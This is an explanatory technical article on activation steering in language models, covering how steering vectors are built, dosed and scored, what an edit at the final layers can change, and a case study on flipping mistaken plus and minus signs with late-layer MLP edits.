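# Steering a language model at a single late layer: when one site controls behaviour

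## How activation steering works

Activation steering changes what a language model does by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to its internal state while it runs. It leaves the trained weights unchanged. Researchers have used it to make a model flatter its user more or less, and to pull whatever it writes towards weddings.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, applied activation steering to models that call software tools. They gave each model a list of fifteen tools, including a weather service and a translator, and a request that needed one of them. For each tool, they averaged the model's internal state over two or three example requests. To switch a model from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's, multiplied the difference by 0.7 and added it once, at the last layer and the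 last token of the prompt. Across eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the steered model named the target tool in 56 to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, compared with 0 to 1% without steering.

The success rate fits two explanations. The last layer may encode the model's choice of tool, and the vector may have changed that choice. Or, more simply, the vector may have raised the score of one tool's name just before the model wrote it, which would work however the model normally picks a tool. In either case, the experiment identifies a layer and a direction that can be edited to change a behaviour predictably, whatever the model normally uses that direction for. How much an edit near the output can do, and what it reveals about the model, depends on how the network builds up its answer.

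### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token in a table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) writes out one layer in two lines:

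Y = X + attention(norm(X))

Z = Y + MLP(norm(Y))

Here X is the stream coming in, Z is the stream going out, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted early can still affect the last layer, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out. Later layers may also partly cancel its effect, which is known as self-repair.

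After the last layer, the model rescales the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product of a token's row with the stream is that token's logit, its score as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) shows that, for a given value of the final rescaling, each logit splits exactly into one contribution from the initial lookup and one from each sublayer.

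Layer numbers are not comparable across models, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also reports relative depth, which is the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer, counting from 0. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.74 (20/27) in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, but 0.25 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) uses the same measure and counts layers as middle from about 0.25 and late from 0.75, so the late layers in the 28-layer model are 21 to 27. Papers also differ on whether they add the vector before or after a layer. This hardly matters halfway through the model, but it does at the end, because only the final rescaling and the unembedding follow the last layer.

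### The edit, and where the vector comes from

The edit itself is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Activation steering replaces the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token position with h′ = h + αv, where v is the steering vector. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is towards the behaviour or away from it. The layers above then run as usual on h′. A site is one layer's residual stream at specified token positions.

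The most common way to compute v is to take a difference of means. Suppose the stream held two numbers instead of the 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B. Two weather requests produce (2, 1) and (4, 1), with a mean of (3, 1). Two translation requests produce (1, 4) and (1, 6), with a mean of (1, 5). Subtracting the weather mean from the translation mean gives v = (−2, 4). If a new weather request produces (3, 2), the edit with α = 0.5 moves it to (2, 4), which is closer to the translation mean than to the weather mean. Averaging tends to cancel out details peculiar to one request, such as the name of a city, but v keeps any consistent difference between the two groups, whether or not the experimenter wanted it.

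In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced steering vectors found by training. They froze the 12-layer version of GPT-2, chose a sentence, and adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until adding it made the model write that sentence. Vectors added at layers 6 and 7, around the middle, recovered their sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. Vectors added right before the unembedding scored 6.72.

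Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors without training. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of internal states from the other, and added the difference to the model's internal states on other prompts. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions were wedding-related, compared with about 2% without it. That layer was the sixth of 48, at a relative depth of about 0.13.

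A single pair is noisy, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; cited in later papers as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) uses hundreds. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter against it. The stream is recorded at that letter, and because the preceding text is identical, subtracting one recording from the other removes most of what is irrelevant. When Llama 2 7B Chat was asked whether people should eat only dessert, it called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 of 32 (relative depth 0.42), and advised a balanced diet with the vector subtracted.

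Researchers also compute steering vectors in other ways. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, scale every recorded state to length 1 before averaging, so that long vectors do not dominate the mean. A vector can also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from one layer's states. The probe learns one weight for each number in the stream, and these weights form a vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) adds such a vector to the stream alongside the difference of means. A direction that detects a property well may still have little effect when added, which matters for the choice of layer.

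Training the vector directly, as Subramani and colleagues did, can work better than using a difference of means. In *What's in a Name?*, a 2026 study of models that guess what a drug is from parts of its name, a trained direction flipped 76% of answers in one test group, while the difference of means at the same layer flipped 30%. But because training optimizes the vector to produce the outcome, success is weaker evidence that the model already used such a direction.

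The unembedding also provides ready-made steering vectors. Each of its rows points towards a higher score for one token, so the difference between two rows favours one token over the other. Wu and colleagues built such an "output direction" from the tool names. At the last layer, it switched at least as many tool calls as their averages did, as expected, since an edit there can only shift logits. Sparse autoencoders are another source of vectors. These auxiliary networks are trained to rebuild the stream from a few active features out of a large dictionary, and each feature has its own direction in the stream. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) looks for features active across a whole batch of examples, tries each one's direction as a steering vector and keeps the best.

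### Layer, position, dose and score

Researchers running a steering experiment have to decide where in the model to add the vector, at which tokens, how much of it to add, and how to tell whether the steering worked.

The choice of layer alone can determine whether steering works. On Llama-8B-Instruct, *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that difference-of-means steering does almost nothing at early layers, improves performance at layer 15 of 32 (relative depth 0.48) and harms it at some other layers. Most researchers therefore search for the best layer. Raj first tries every layer with α at −1 and +1, then tests nine strengths at each of nine layers around the best one. Others choose a layer based on the architecture. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) picks layer 40, partly because half the network then remains for the vector to act on. A search over layers will find one that looks good partly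 by luck, so Raj fixes the chosen layer and strength before measuring the effect on fresh questions.

The choice of token positions varies as much. Wu and colleagues edit a single token once. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so it affects each new token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds its vector at every position. A single edit made below the top layer can still influence later text, because attention in the remaining layers carries the changed state forward.

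Dose causes the most trouble in comparisons between layers. Papers conventionally report α in raw units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes, but the same raw α can have different effects at different layers. Every sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the stream, so the effect depends on the added vector's length relative to the stream's. The stream's length can change sharply over a few layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) puts it at about 75 at layer 22 of a 26-layer model (relative depth 0.88) and about 188 at layer 24 (0.96). A vector of length 30 would be 40% of the stream's length at layer 22 and 16% at layer 24. The paper's own coefficients scale with the stream's length, so the same settings added a vector about 2.5 times longer at layer 24, and the paper attributes the incoherent text there to this larger addition. A report that steering fails at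 a late layer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the added vector.

The remedy is to state the dose as a fraction. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

Here ‖αv‖ is the length of the added vector and r is the average length of the stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) and Lu and colleagues instead scale the vector to the state at each token, so a setting of 0.1 always means a tenth of that state's length. Using equal fractions makes steering strengths comparable, but not necessarily equally safe. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the stream had a length of 244 to 391 at the layers tested, while the difference-of-means vectors had a length of only 33 to 59. Adding a vector as long as the stream would therefore have made a change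 about seven times larger than the contrasts in the data. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of strength as still largely heuristic. It also describes an upper limit, beyond which a few tokens receive all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt.

How an experimenter scores behaviour can change the verdict. For questions with two answers, Raj takes the logits of the two options, z⁺ for the behaviour and z⁻ against it, and computes the probability of the first as if no other token existed:

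π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

This measure picks up shifts too small to change the answer. If the option showing the behaviour trails the other by 4 logits and steering cuts the gap to 1, π rises from 0.02 to 0.27, but a model that always writes the likelier option still won't show the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour, which is closer to ordinary use but relies on another model's judgement. Exact-match results also depend on how much of the output has to match. With 150 tools on the list, Wu and colleagues' steering succeeded nearly every time when only the first token of the tool's name had to match, and in 20 to 25% of cases when the model had to write the full name.

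### Reading a layer, and ruling out mere disturbance

Arguments about where a model settles its output often rely on two tools, the linear probe and the logit lens. A linear probe tests whether a layer's state carries some piece of information. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as though it were the last, to show which token already scores highest there. Agarwal and colleagues use the lens on models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. At the token just before the sign, they subtract the logit of the other sign from the logit of the sign the model wrote, and track the difference from layer to layer. Because the lens measures alignment with the output matrix, it can miss information that a middle layer holds in some other form.

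Any large enough edit to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a steering result needs a control. The usual one is the random-direction control, which repeats the edit with a random vector of equal length. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, random vectors switched at most 3 of the 210 pairs at any layer tested. Agarwal and colleagues flipped many wrong signs in four of five models by subtracting a direction associated with minus signs, while random directions of the same size flipped 1 case in 923.

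A random vector is an easy control to beat because, in thousands of dimensions, it lies almost at right angles to anything the model responds to. Raj adds a stricter control, a vector built from the same examples with their labels shuffled, which tests whether the effect depends on the contrast between the groups. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also requires that a vector for a rival concept push the result the other way. Passing all of these tests shows that the direction affects the output. At the last layer, however, an unembedding row would pass many of them regardless of its role in how the model computed its answer.

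## What an edit can still change when few layers remain

Only the final rescaling and the unembedding follow the last layer, so we can calculate algebraically the full effect of an edit there on the next token. An edit at an earlier layer also passes through attention and MLP sublayers, whose response depends on the text, so we can find its effect only by experiment.

### A final-layer edit shifts the logits

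Let h be the residual stream after the last layer, s its size (the root mean square of its entries) and W_U the unembedding. The final rescaling divides h by s and multiplies each entry by a fixed learned weight, which W_U can absorb. The logits are then:

z = W_U h / s

Adding αv to h while holding s fixed gives:

z′ = W_U (h + αv) / s = z + αW_U v / s

In units where s = 1, the logits shift by αW_U v, so each token's logit moves by α times the dot product of its unembedding row with v. The shift doesn't depend on the state h, so it is the same in every context.

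The same shift can still have very different effects on the probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the vector shifts their logits by (−1, +2, 0):

| Context | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Close contest, unsteered | (2, 1, 0) | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Close contest, steered | (1, 3, 0) | 11%, 84%, 4% |
| Large margin, unsteered | (10, 0, 0) | 99.99%, 0.005%, 0.005% |
| Large margin, steered | (9, 2, 0) | 99.9%, 0.09%, 0.01% |

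In both contexts, the second token gains 3 logits on the first, which multiplies the odds between them by e³, or about 20. That is enough to overturn a 67 to 24 lead, but it makes no practical difference when the odds start at about 1 in 22,000. A late push can therefore change which token leads only when the margin is small. Likewise, whether a push near the output can correct the wrong plus and minus signs that Agarwal and colleagues studied depends on how far ahead the wrong sign already is.

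A larger dose can close the large margin in the second context, where making the first two tokens equally likely takes a gain of 10 logits, or 3.3 times the original dose. In the first context, however, that larger dose would give the second token 99.9% of the probability and leave almost no variety in what the model writes.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for concepts instead of tokens. Steering shifts the log-odds between two concepts by an amount proportional to the dose and independent of the context. The derivation assumes that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular and that the model reads each concept along the direction used for steering. The rule for tokens at the last layer needs neither assumption and requires only that s is constant.

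*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a simplified model whose steered logits are W(h + αv), which is the final-layer case without the rescaling. There, as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls, and tokens unrelated to the target concept peak before those that belong to it. A token gains probability as long as its logit shift exceeds the probability-weighted average shift, and this average rises as the favoured tokens gain probability. The third token in the example follows this pattern, rising from 9.0% to 9.1% at a tenth of the dose and then falling to 4% at the full dose. The peaks fall at different doses in different contexts, so no single α suits every prompt.

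Normalisation complicates the picture, because the edit also changes the size of the stream. If the size goes from s to s′, the logits become:

z′ = (s / s′) z + αW_U v / s′

Suppose v is perpendicular to h and the added vector is three quarters as long as h. Then s′ is 1.25 times s, and a margin of 10 logits shrinks to 8 before counting the added vector's own effect on the logits. For very large α, s′ grows in proportion to α and the contribution of the original logits shrinks toward zero, so the output eventually stops depending on the prompt. Even when α is small, s differs between contexts. The same added vector shifts the logits in the same direction in every context, but it shifts them half as much when h is twice as long, unless the experimenter scales α to the length of h.

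*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes almost the same edit as a final-layer steering vector without access to the model's internal state. The method learns one number for each token in the vocabulary and adds it to that token's logit at every step. This is more flexible than a steering vector, which in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 adjustable numbers for about 150,000 tokens and so cannot shift each token's logit independently.

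Cohen and colleagues also work out what a fixed shift gives up. They define the ideal correction as the one that earns the most reward without moving the model too far from its normal behaviour. For each candidate token, it depends on how well the answer would turn out if the model wrote that token now and then continued as usual. This varies with the prompt and with the text so far. A fixed shift matches the ideal only if the correction follows the same pattern across tokens everywhere, apart from a constant added to all logits, which the softmax ignores. Their guarantee on the improvement in reward subtracts a penalty for any mismatch:

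penalty = R ε √(T/8)

Here R is the range of the reward, ε bounds the mismatch between the fixed and ideal corrections, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. The penalty doubles when the answer is four times as long. Even so, the learned shift improved accuracy on mathematical and reasoning benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues expect such a shift to help with formatting and with when to end an answer, because these require similar tokens in many contexts. However, it cannot determine which steps a proof needs.

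An experimenter can get around this limit by choosing a new vector for each request, as Wu and colleagues did when they picked one for each pair of tools. The edit then depends on the context, but only because the experimenter has already decided which tool the model should call.

### How an edit reaches later tokens

Most behaviours of interest take more than one token to show. Inside the network, one position can influence another only through attention. At each position, every attention sublayer computes a key and a value from the residual stream. At a later position, the sublayer compares that position's query with the earlier keys to set a weight for each position, then takes the weighted average of their values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes how a model stores the keys and values of past tokens in a cache so it can reuse them at each step.

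An edit at one layer changes the stream that enters the layers above, and so changes the keys and values those layers store. In a 28-layer model with layers numbered from 0, a vector added after layer 13 (relative depth 0.48) can alter the keys and values of 14 layers. A vector added after layer 26 (0.96) can alter those of only one layer, and a vector added after layer 27 (1.0) cannot alter any.

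A final-layer edit can affect later tokens only through the text it produces. Each token the model picks is fed back into the first layer and produces keys and values in every layer. If a single edit doesn't change which token the model picks, the rest of the text stays the same. If it does, the model continues exactly as it would if someone had typed the new token into the answer. Repeating the edit at every position shifts the logits each time, but each edit still affects later positions only through the token picked.

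This route can have large effects because the first word of an answer can shape the rest, but the model can still return to the answer it would have given without the edit. With 150 tools on the list, Wu and colleagues' steering produced the right first token far more often than the right full name. A single edit at the end of the network would select the opening of a name, and the model would then complete the name using the keys and values stored for the request, which still point to the original tool.

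Several methods edit the stored keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* changes them once, at chosen tokens, to make a model reason in a more structured way. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers with the values alone, because also doing arithmetic on the keys cut coherence to 27%. In a Qwen model, editing the values in 12 of 36 layers, at 33 to 66% of the model's depth, had the same effect as editing them in every layer. In a Llama model, editing the same range of depths had 92% of the all-layer effect.

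*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) compares replacing stored keys and values with the older method of placing learned ones in front of a text. It calls replacement the stronger intervention because it changes how the model represents the content itself. These studies show that stored keys and values can carry a change in behaviour to later tokens, but not how much of an ordinary steering vector's effect takes this route.

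### One trained vector at each layer

The most direct way to compare what an edit can do at each depth is to train a separate vector at every layer of the same model. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards this in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, where they trained vectors at all layers at once. They froze each model's weights and used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66% to 87%, the same score as training all the weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from under 1% to 74%, compared with 79% for full training. Part of a jump that large may come from learning the answer format.

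When vectors were trained at every layer together, nobody could tell which layers mattered. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by the same group, revised in 2026, trained one vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. For each problem, the model sampled 16 answers, a checker marked them, and training adjusted the vector to make the better answers more likely. The group then measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, sampling with the same randomness as in training. The last column below shows what share of the accuracy gap between the untrained model and full training each vector closed.

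| Model and vector | Relative depth | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no vector | – | 14.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, last layer (27) | 1.0 | 29.4% | 51% |
| Qwen, penultimate layer (26) | 0.96 | 36.9% | 77% |
| Qwen, best single layer (16) | 0.59 | 40.1% | 87% |
| Qwen, all layers | 0 to 1 | 42.9% | 97% |
| Qwen, full training | – | 43.8% | 100% |
| Llama, no vector | – | 11.7% | 0% |
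| Llama, last layer (31) | 1.0 | 14.7% | 20% |
| Llama, penultimate layer (30) | 0.97 | 20.1% | 57% |
| Llama, best single layer (9) | 0.29 | 24.7% | 88% |
| Llama, all layers | 0 to 1 | 25.8% | 96% |
| Llama, full training | – | 26.4% | 100% |

Training searches for a good vector at each layer, so these scores estimate the most that one fixed vector can achieve there. A weak score at the last layer is unlikely to come from a poorly chosen direction or strength, as it might with a difference-of-means vector. Which layer scored best matters less, since several others scored within a point of it.

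A fixed shift in the logits could close half the gap in Qwen, which is surprising because it cannot adapt to the problem. The explanation turned out to be a single word, "To". The vector's direction was closest to the unembedding row for "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular). Across 1,000 problems, the vector raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mostly at the first word of the answer.

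The group then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. An answer that opens with "To" presumably continues with something like "To solve this problem", and the model then uses the skill it already had. Most of the last-layer vector's gain therefore came through the text route. The vector raised "To" above closely ranked alternatives for the opening word, and every layer of the network then processed that word.

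In Llama, the last-layer vector had a weaker version of the same effect. It did not align strongly with any token (cosine similarity was at most 0.12), and it mainly promoted "Step" as the first word. Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved the untrained model. When the model always picked the most likely token instead of sampling, this prefix did better than the vector, which gave an accuracy of 21.6%, compared with 21.5% for the untrained model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* suggests that the vector disturbs later steps because it is still applied after the first word, whereas a prefix acts only once.

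Qwen's results also depend on how tokens are picked. Without sampling, the last-layer vector reached 38.7% and the penultimate one 39.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 7.5 points to less than one. The untrained model also improved, from 14.3% to 24.8%. Much of the last layer's disadvantage in the table therefore comes from sampling unlikely tokens, which a fixed shift can do little to prevent.

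A vector added one layer earlier, at the penultimate layer, has only one attention sublayer and one MLP between it and the output. To find out which of these the vector acted through in Qwen, the group added it at different points in the last layer. Its benefit fell to about that of the last-layer vector when they added it after the whole layer, where it could only shift the logits. It kept over half its gain when they added it after attention but before the MLP. Changing the queries or keys of any one attention head made little difference, but adding the vector to the values of one particular head recovered the full effect.

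That last result is not evidence that information moves between tokens. Attention weights sum to 1, so adding the same vector to the values at every position adds a constant to the head's output, whatever the weights are. The head acts as a fixed matrix that transforms the vector before it reaches the MLP. This reasoning ignores the rescaling before attention, but a vector trained directly between attention and the MLP matched the penultimate vector. The penultimate vector in Qwen therefore works mainly through the MLP and the unembedding.

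The MLP is nonlinear, so its response to a fixed vector can depend on the text. Besides making "To" more likely at the start, the penultimate vector promoted words about process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and tokens that begin a new line or a comment in Python code. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* suggests that the process words may keep the model from ending its answer too soon. In Llama, the penultimate vector kept about 70% of its gain when it bypassed attention, and no single head accounted for the rest. The group could not tell whether several heads acted together or attention hardly mattered, because a vector trained for insertion after attention did just as well.

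For Qwen, the group also measured how each layer's vector had changed the stream by the time it reached the output, averaged over many tokens. The change from the last-layer vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 with the changes from other layers, which all had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. So the vectors from layers 0 to 26 push the final state in broadly similar directions, while the last-layer vector pushes it in a different one. Even if edits at a middle layer and the last layer both improve accuracy, that doesn't show that they do the same thing.

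These averages don't show how much the change varies from token to token. For a vector added at layer 0, the similarity between the change at a single token and the average change fell to 0.31 by layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. The layers in between make the change depend on the context. A vector added at the last layer makes the same change at every token, so its similarity is always 1.

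Having more layers left did not always help, though. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen (relative depth 0.85 and 0.89) reached only about 21%, well below the last layer's score. The group traced the problem to rescaling by the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector inserted just after that step did about as well as the layer 25 vector, which reached 38.2%. A poor result at one late layer can therefore come from a single normalisation step, so it is weak evidence about late layers in general.

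### What the second half of the network does

The effect of a late edit also depends on what the remaining layers normally do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten GSM8K problems. They ran the model on each problem with and without a given layer and recorded how much the outputs of the layers after it changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those outputs substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the final probabilities about as much. The layers in the second half thus matter for the answer, but each works largely independently of the others.

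The logit lens results were consistent with this. Around the middle of the network, the lens's predictions began to approach the model's final output, and its five most likely tokens increasingly matched the final five. From this, Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and computes few new results for other layers to use. They found no sign that the model does more of its work in later layers when problems are harder.

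Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which describes several open models as guessing first and refining later. The early layers favour common words as provisional guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the models identify the valid options in the first half of the network and settle on an answer in the second. When a model recalls a fact that takes several tokens to write, the first token needs more layers than the rest. The first token may therefore still be undecided at a layer where the later tokens would be nearly settled.

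Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that abstract rules form in the middle layers. They gave models patterns such as ABBA using two non-overlapping sets of words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise the pattern in one set and tested it on the other. The probe transferred best when it read what the middle layers added to the stream, and the identity of the words became harder to recover at similar depths. They argue that the outer layers mainly preserve and pass on information. In a separate test on Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy on reasoning problems fell most when they removed the attention heads that their measure identified as combining information.

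An edit in the last quarter of the network usually comes after the model has computed what the text requires, while it is still selecting the next token. The edit can change that selection, but it is unlikely to supply a missing premise for the model to reason from. Later layers may also partly undo it.

The token position of an edit also matters. In another test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had hardly any effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. They also replaced the state of individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, replacing a state in the first half of the network changed the answer, but it made little difference in the second half, by which point the model had already used the information. A late edit to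 the middle of a prompt will therefore usually do little, and the better place is the position where the model is about to write.

This evidence is limited because the experiments on Llama 3.1 70B used few problems, mostly in mathematics. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), which compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5, also calls for better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses. Skipping a layer differs from steering because it removes what the layer normally writes, whereas a steering vector can add something that the layers above rarely receive. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last MLP turned such a vector into a larger gain than the unembedding could produce alone, so even one remaining layer can increase the vector's effect.

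## The case for late layers: the output choice is made there

The argument for editing in the last quarter of the network is that a model may select between two possible outputs only in its last few layers. If so, an edit there acts directly on the choice rather than on its inputs. The model has already processed the prompt and computed the information the choice depends on, so the edit doesn't disturb those earlier steps. Later layers are also unlikely to undo the edit, because few remain.

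Steering a behaviour at a single late layer works only if earlier layers have not fixed the output choice and the edit is large enough to change it. The first condition can hold without the second.

### When a model settles on a sign

Agarwal and colleagues tested when a model makes a choice between two tokens. When Qwen-2.5-72B worked out the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, it got every product and sum right but wrote one minus where the rule calls for a plus, so it answered 323 instead of 83. The team collected errors like this from five models on determinants, where the signs of the terms alternate, and integration by parts, where each use of the formula brings in another minus. They kept an error only if the first wrong value had the right size and the wrong sign. With correct solutions added for comparison, they had 3,253 cases.

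They replayed each solution exactly as the model had written it, stopped at the token before the sign, and used the logit lens to track the written sign's lead over the other sign across layers. Depending on the model, this lead peaked at a relative depth of 0.75 or more in 72% (Gemma-3-27B) to 97% (Phi-4) of determinant errors, and in 70 to 100% of integration-by-parts errors. In Llama-3.3-70B, the median lead on determinant errors was −0.3 logits halfway through the network and 7.1 at the end.

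Correct signs mostly peaked late too, so the late peak comes from writing a sign, whether or not the sign is right. On 48 plain subtraction problems, four of the five models peaked late every time, usually at the final layer. The exception was Gemma, where only 36% of correct determinant signs peaked late, apparently because layers 5 to 13 of 62 (relative depth 0.08 to 0.21) copy minus signs from the text the model has just written.

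The percentages for determinants leave out about a third of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues counted only the 703 of 1,080 errors in which the written sign led by at least 2 logits at the final layer. When they counted every held-out determinant error, the share that peaked in roughly the last quarter of layers fell from 94 to 79% in Llama, from 80 to 61% in Qwen and from 95 to 52% in Mistral-Small-24B. The omitted errors, where the written sign had a smaller lead, are also the easiest to flip, so the evidence on timing and steering comes from partly different cases.

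A late peak also doesn't prove that the model chose late. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a sign determined earlier would show up in the middle of the network. But a middle layer could determine the sign in a form the lens can't read, and a later layer could then convert it into one the lens can.

Their own results hint that this happens. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could measure how much each MLP added to the lead. In Qwen, the MLPs at layers 75 and 78 of 80 (relative depth 0.95 and 0.99) pushed towards minus on determinants, whichever sign the model was writing. They call a layer like this a stamp. In Llama, the MLP at layer 79 (1.0) pushed towards whichever sign the model was about to write, and they call this an amplifier. For an amplifier to work, some earlier computation must already have favoured one sign, so the last layer in Llama may only strengthen a choice made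 earlier.

### Flipping the sign

To change the sign, Agarwal and colleagues edited the output of two late MLPs in each model at the token before the sign:

m′ = m − α (m · d) d

Here m is the MLP's output, and d is the unit vector pointing from the unembedding row for "plus" to the row for "minus". The product m · d measures how far the MLP pushes towards "minus". Setting α = 1 removes that push, and a larger α reverses it. For example, if the MLP pushes 2 units towards "minus", then at α = 3 it pushes 4 units towards "plus". The size of the edit therefore depends on the MLP's output, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount every time.

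The table shows the results at α = 3. In each of the last three columns, the first figure is for determinants and the second for integration by parts.

| Model | Layers edited | Relative depth | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs flipped | Correct plus signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 58 and 60 of 62 | 0.95, 0.98 | 39%, 54% | 59%, 37% | 10%, 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38 and 39 of 40 | 0.97, 1.0 | 34%, 76% | 63%, 75% | 79%, 93% |
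| Phi-4-14B | 37 and 39 of 40 | 0.95, 1.0 | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% | 4%, 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77 and 79 of 80 (77 and 78 for integration) | 0.97, 1.0 (0.97, 0.99) | 35%, 81% | 95%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75 and 78 of 80 | 0.95, 0.99 | 28%, 37% | 42%, 0% | 0%, no cases |

The best result came from Llama on integration by parts, where the edit flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in problems that Agarwal and colleagues had held out from the earlier analysis. That is a small sample, and adding the cases used to choose the layers brought the count to 21 of 26. On determinants, the edit flipped 42 of 121 cases, and nine of those flips made a correct preference wrong.

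The random-direction control produced only one flip, so it's very unlikely that mere disturbance caused these results. In a second control, applying the same formula at layers 30 and 50 of Llama (relative depth 0.38 and 0.63) hardly moved the lead. But the formula scales the edit to what a layer already writes along d, and middle layers write little along a direction taken from the output matrix, so the edits there were small. This control shows that those layers don't write the sign in this form, but an equally large push there might still work.

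Most of the evidence comes from editing two layers at once, so it only partly supports the idea that a single site controls behaviour. Editing only the best layer at α = 2 flipped 18 of 215 wrong signs in Gemma, 6 of 223 in Mistral and 1 of 143 in Qwen. The effect was larger in Llama, where editing layer 79 alone at α = 2 flipped 32 of 204 wrong signs on determinants. Also editing layer 77 at the same α made little difference, with 32 flips in a slightly smaller group. Editing both layers at α = 3 flipped 71.

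Agarwal and colleagues set six predictions for each model before they scored the held-out problems. Of the 29 predictions that had a pass mark, 23 held, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. Setting the predictions in advance guards against picking out favourable results afterwards, but some pass marks were easy to meet. Gemma's steering prediction, for example, required flipping only 5% of errors. Llama's score covers only determinants, and they added its steering test after fixing the plan, so they label that test exploratory. The result of 13 out of 14 is for integration by parts, which had a separate plan and met 11 of its 12 criteria.

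The paper is also inconsistent about which layers were fixed in advance for Gemma. One appendix lists 58 and 60, while another lists 55 and 58 and says the held-out data later favoured 58 and 60. If the second account is right, the test data influenced the choice of layers behind Gemma's figures in the table.

### The edit controls the sign, not correctness

On determinants, the edit that flipped 35% of Llama's wrong minus signs also flipped 95% of its correct ones. The direction doesn't distinguish correct minus signs from wrong ones, because it comes from the output matrix and encodes only the difference between two tokens. Applying the edit to every minus sign Llama writes would break far more answers than it repaired. Using it for repair would require knowing which signs were wrong, and anyone who knew that could replace the token directly.

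Agarwal and colleagues found further evidence for this by swapping average states at a late layer. Putting the average state from correct solutions into incorrect ones corrected almost none of them. The reverse swap made 79 of 107 correct answers wrong in Mistral. The late layers evidently push the output towards a sign but hold no usable record of which sign the calculation requires.

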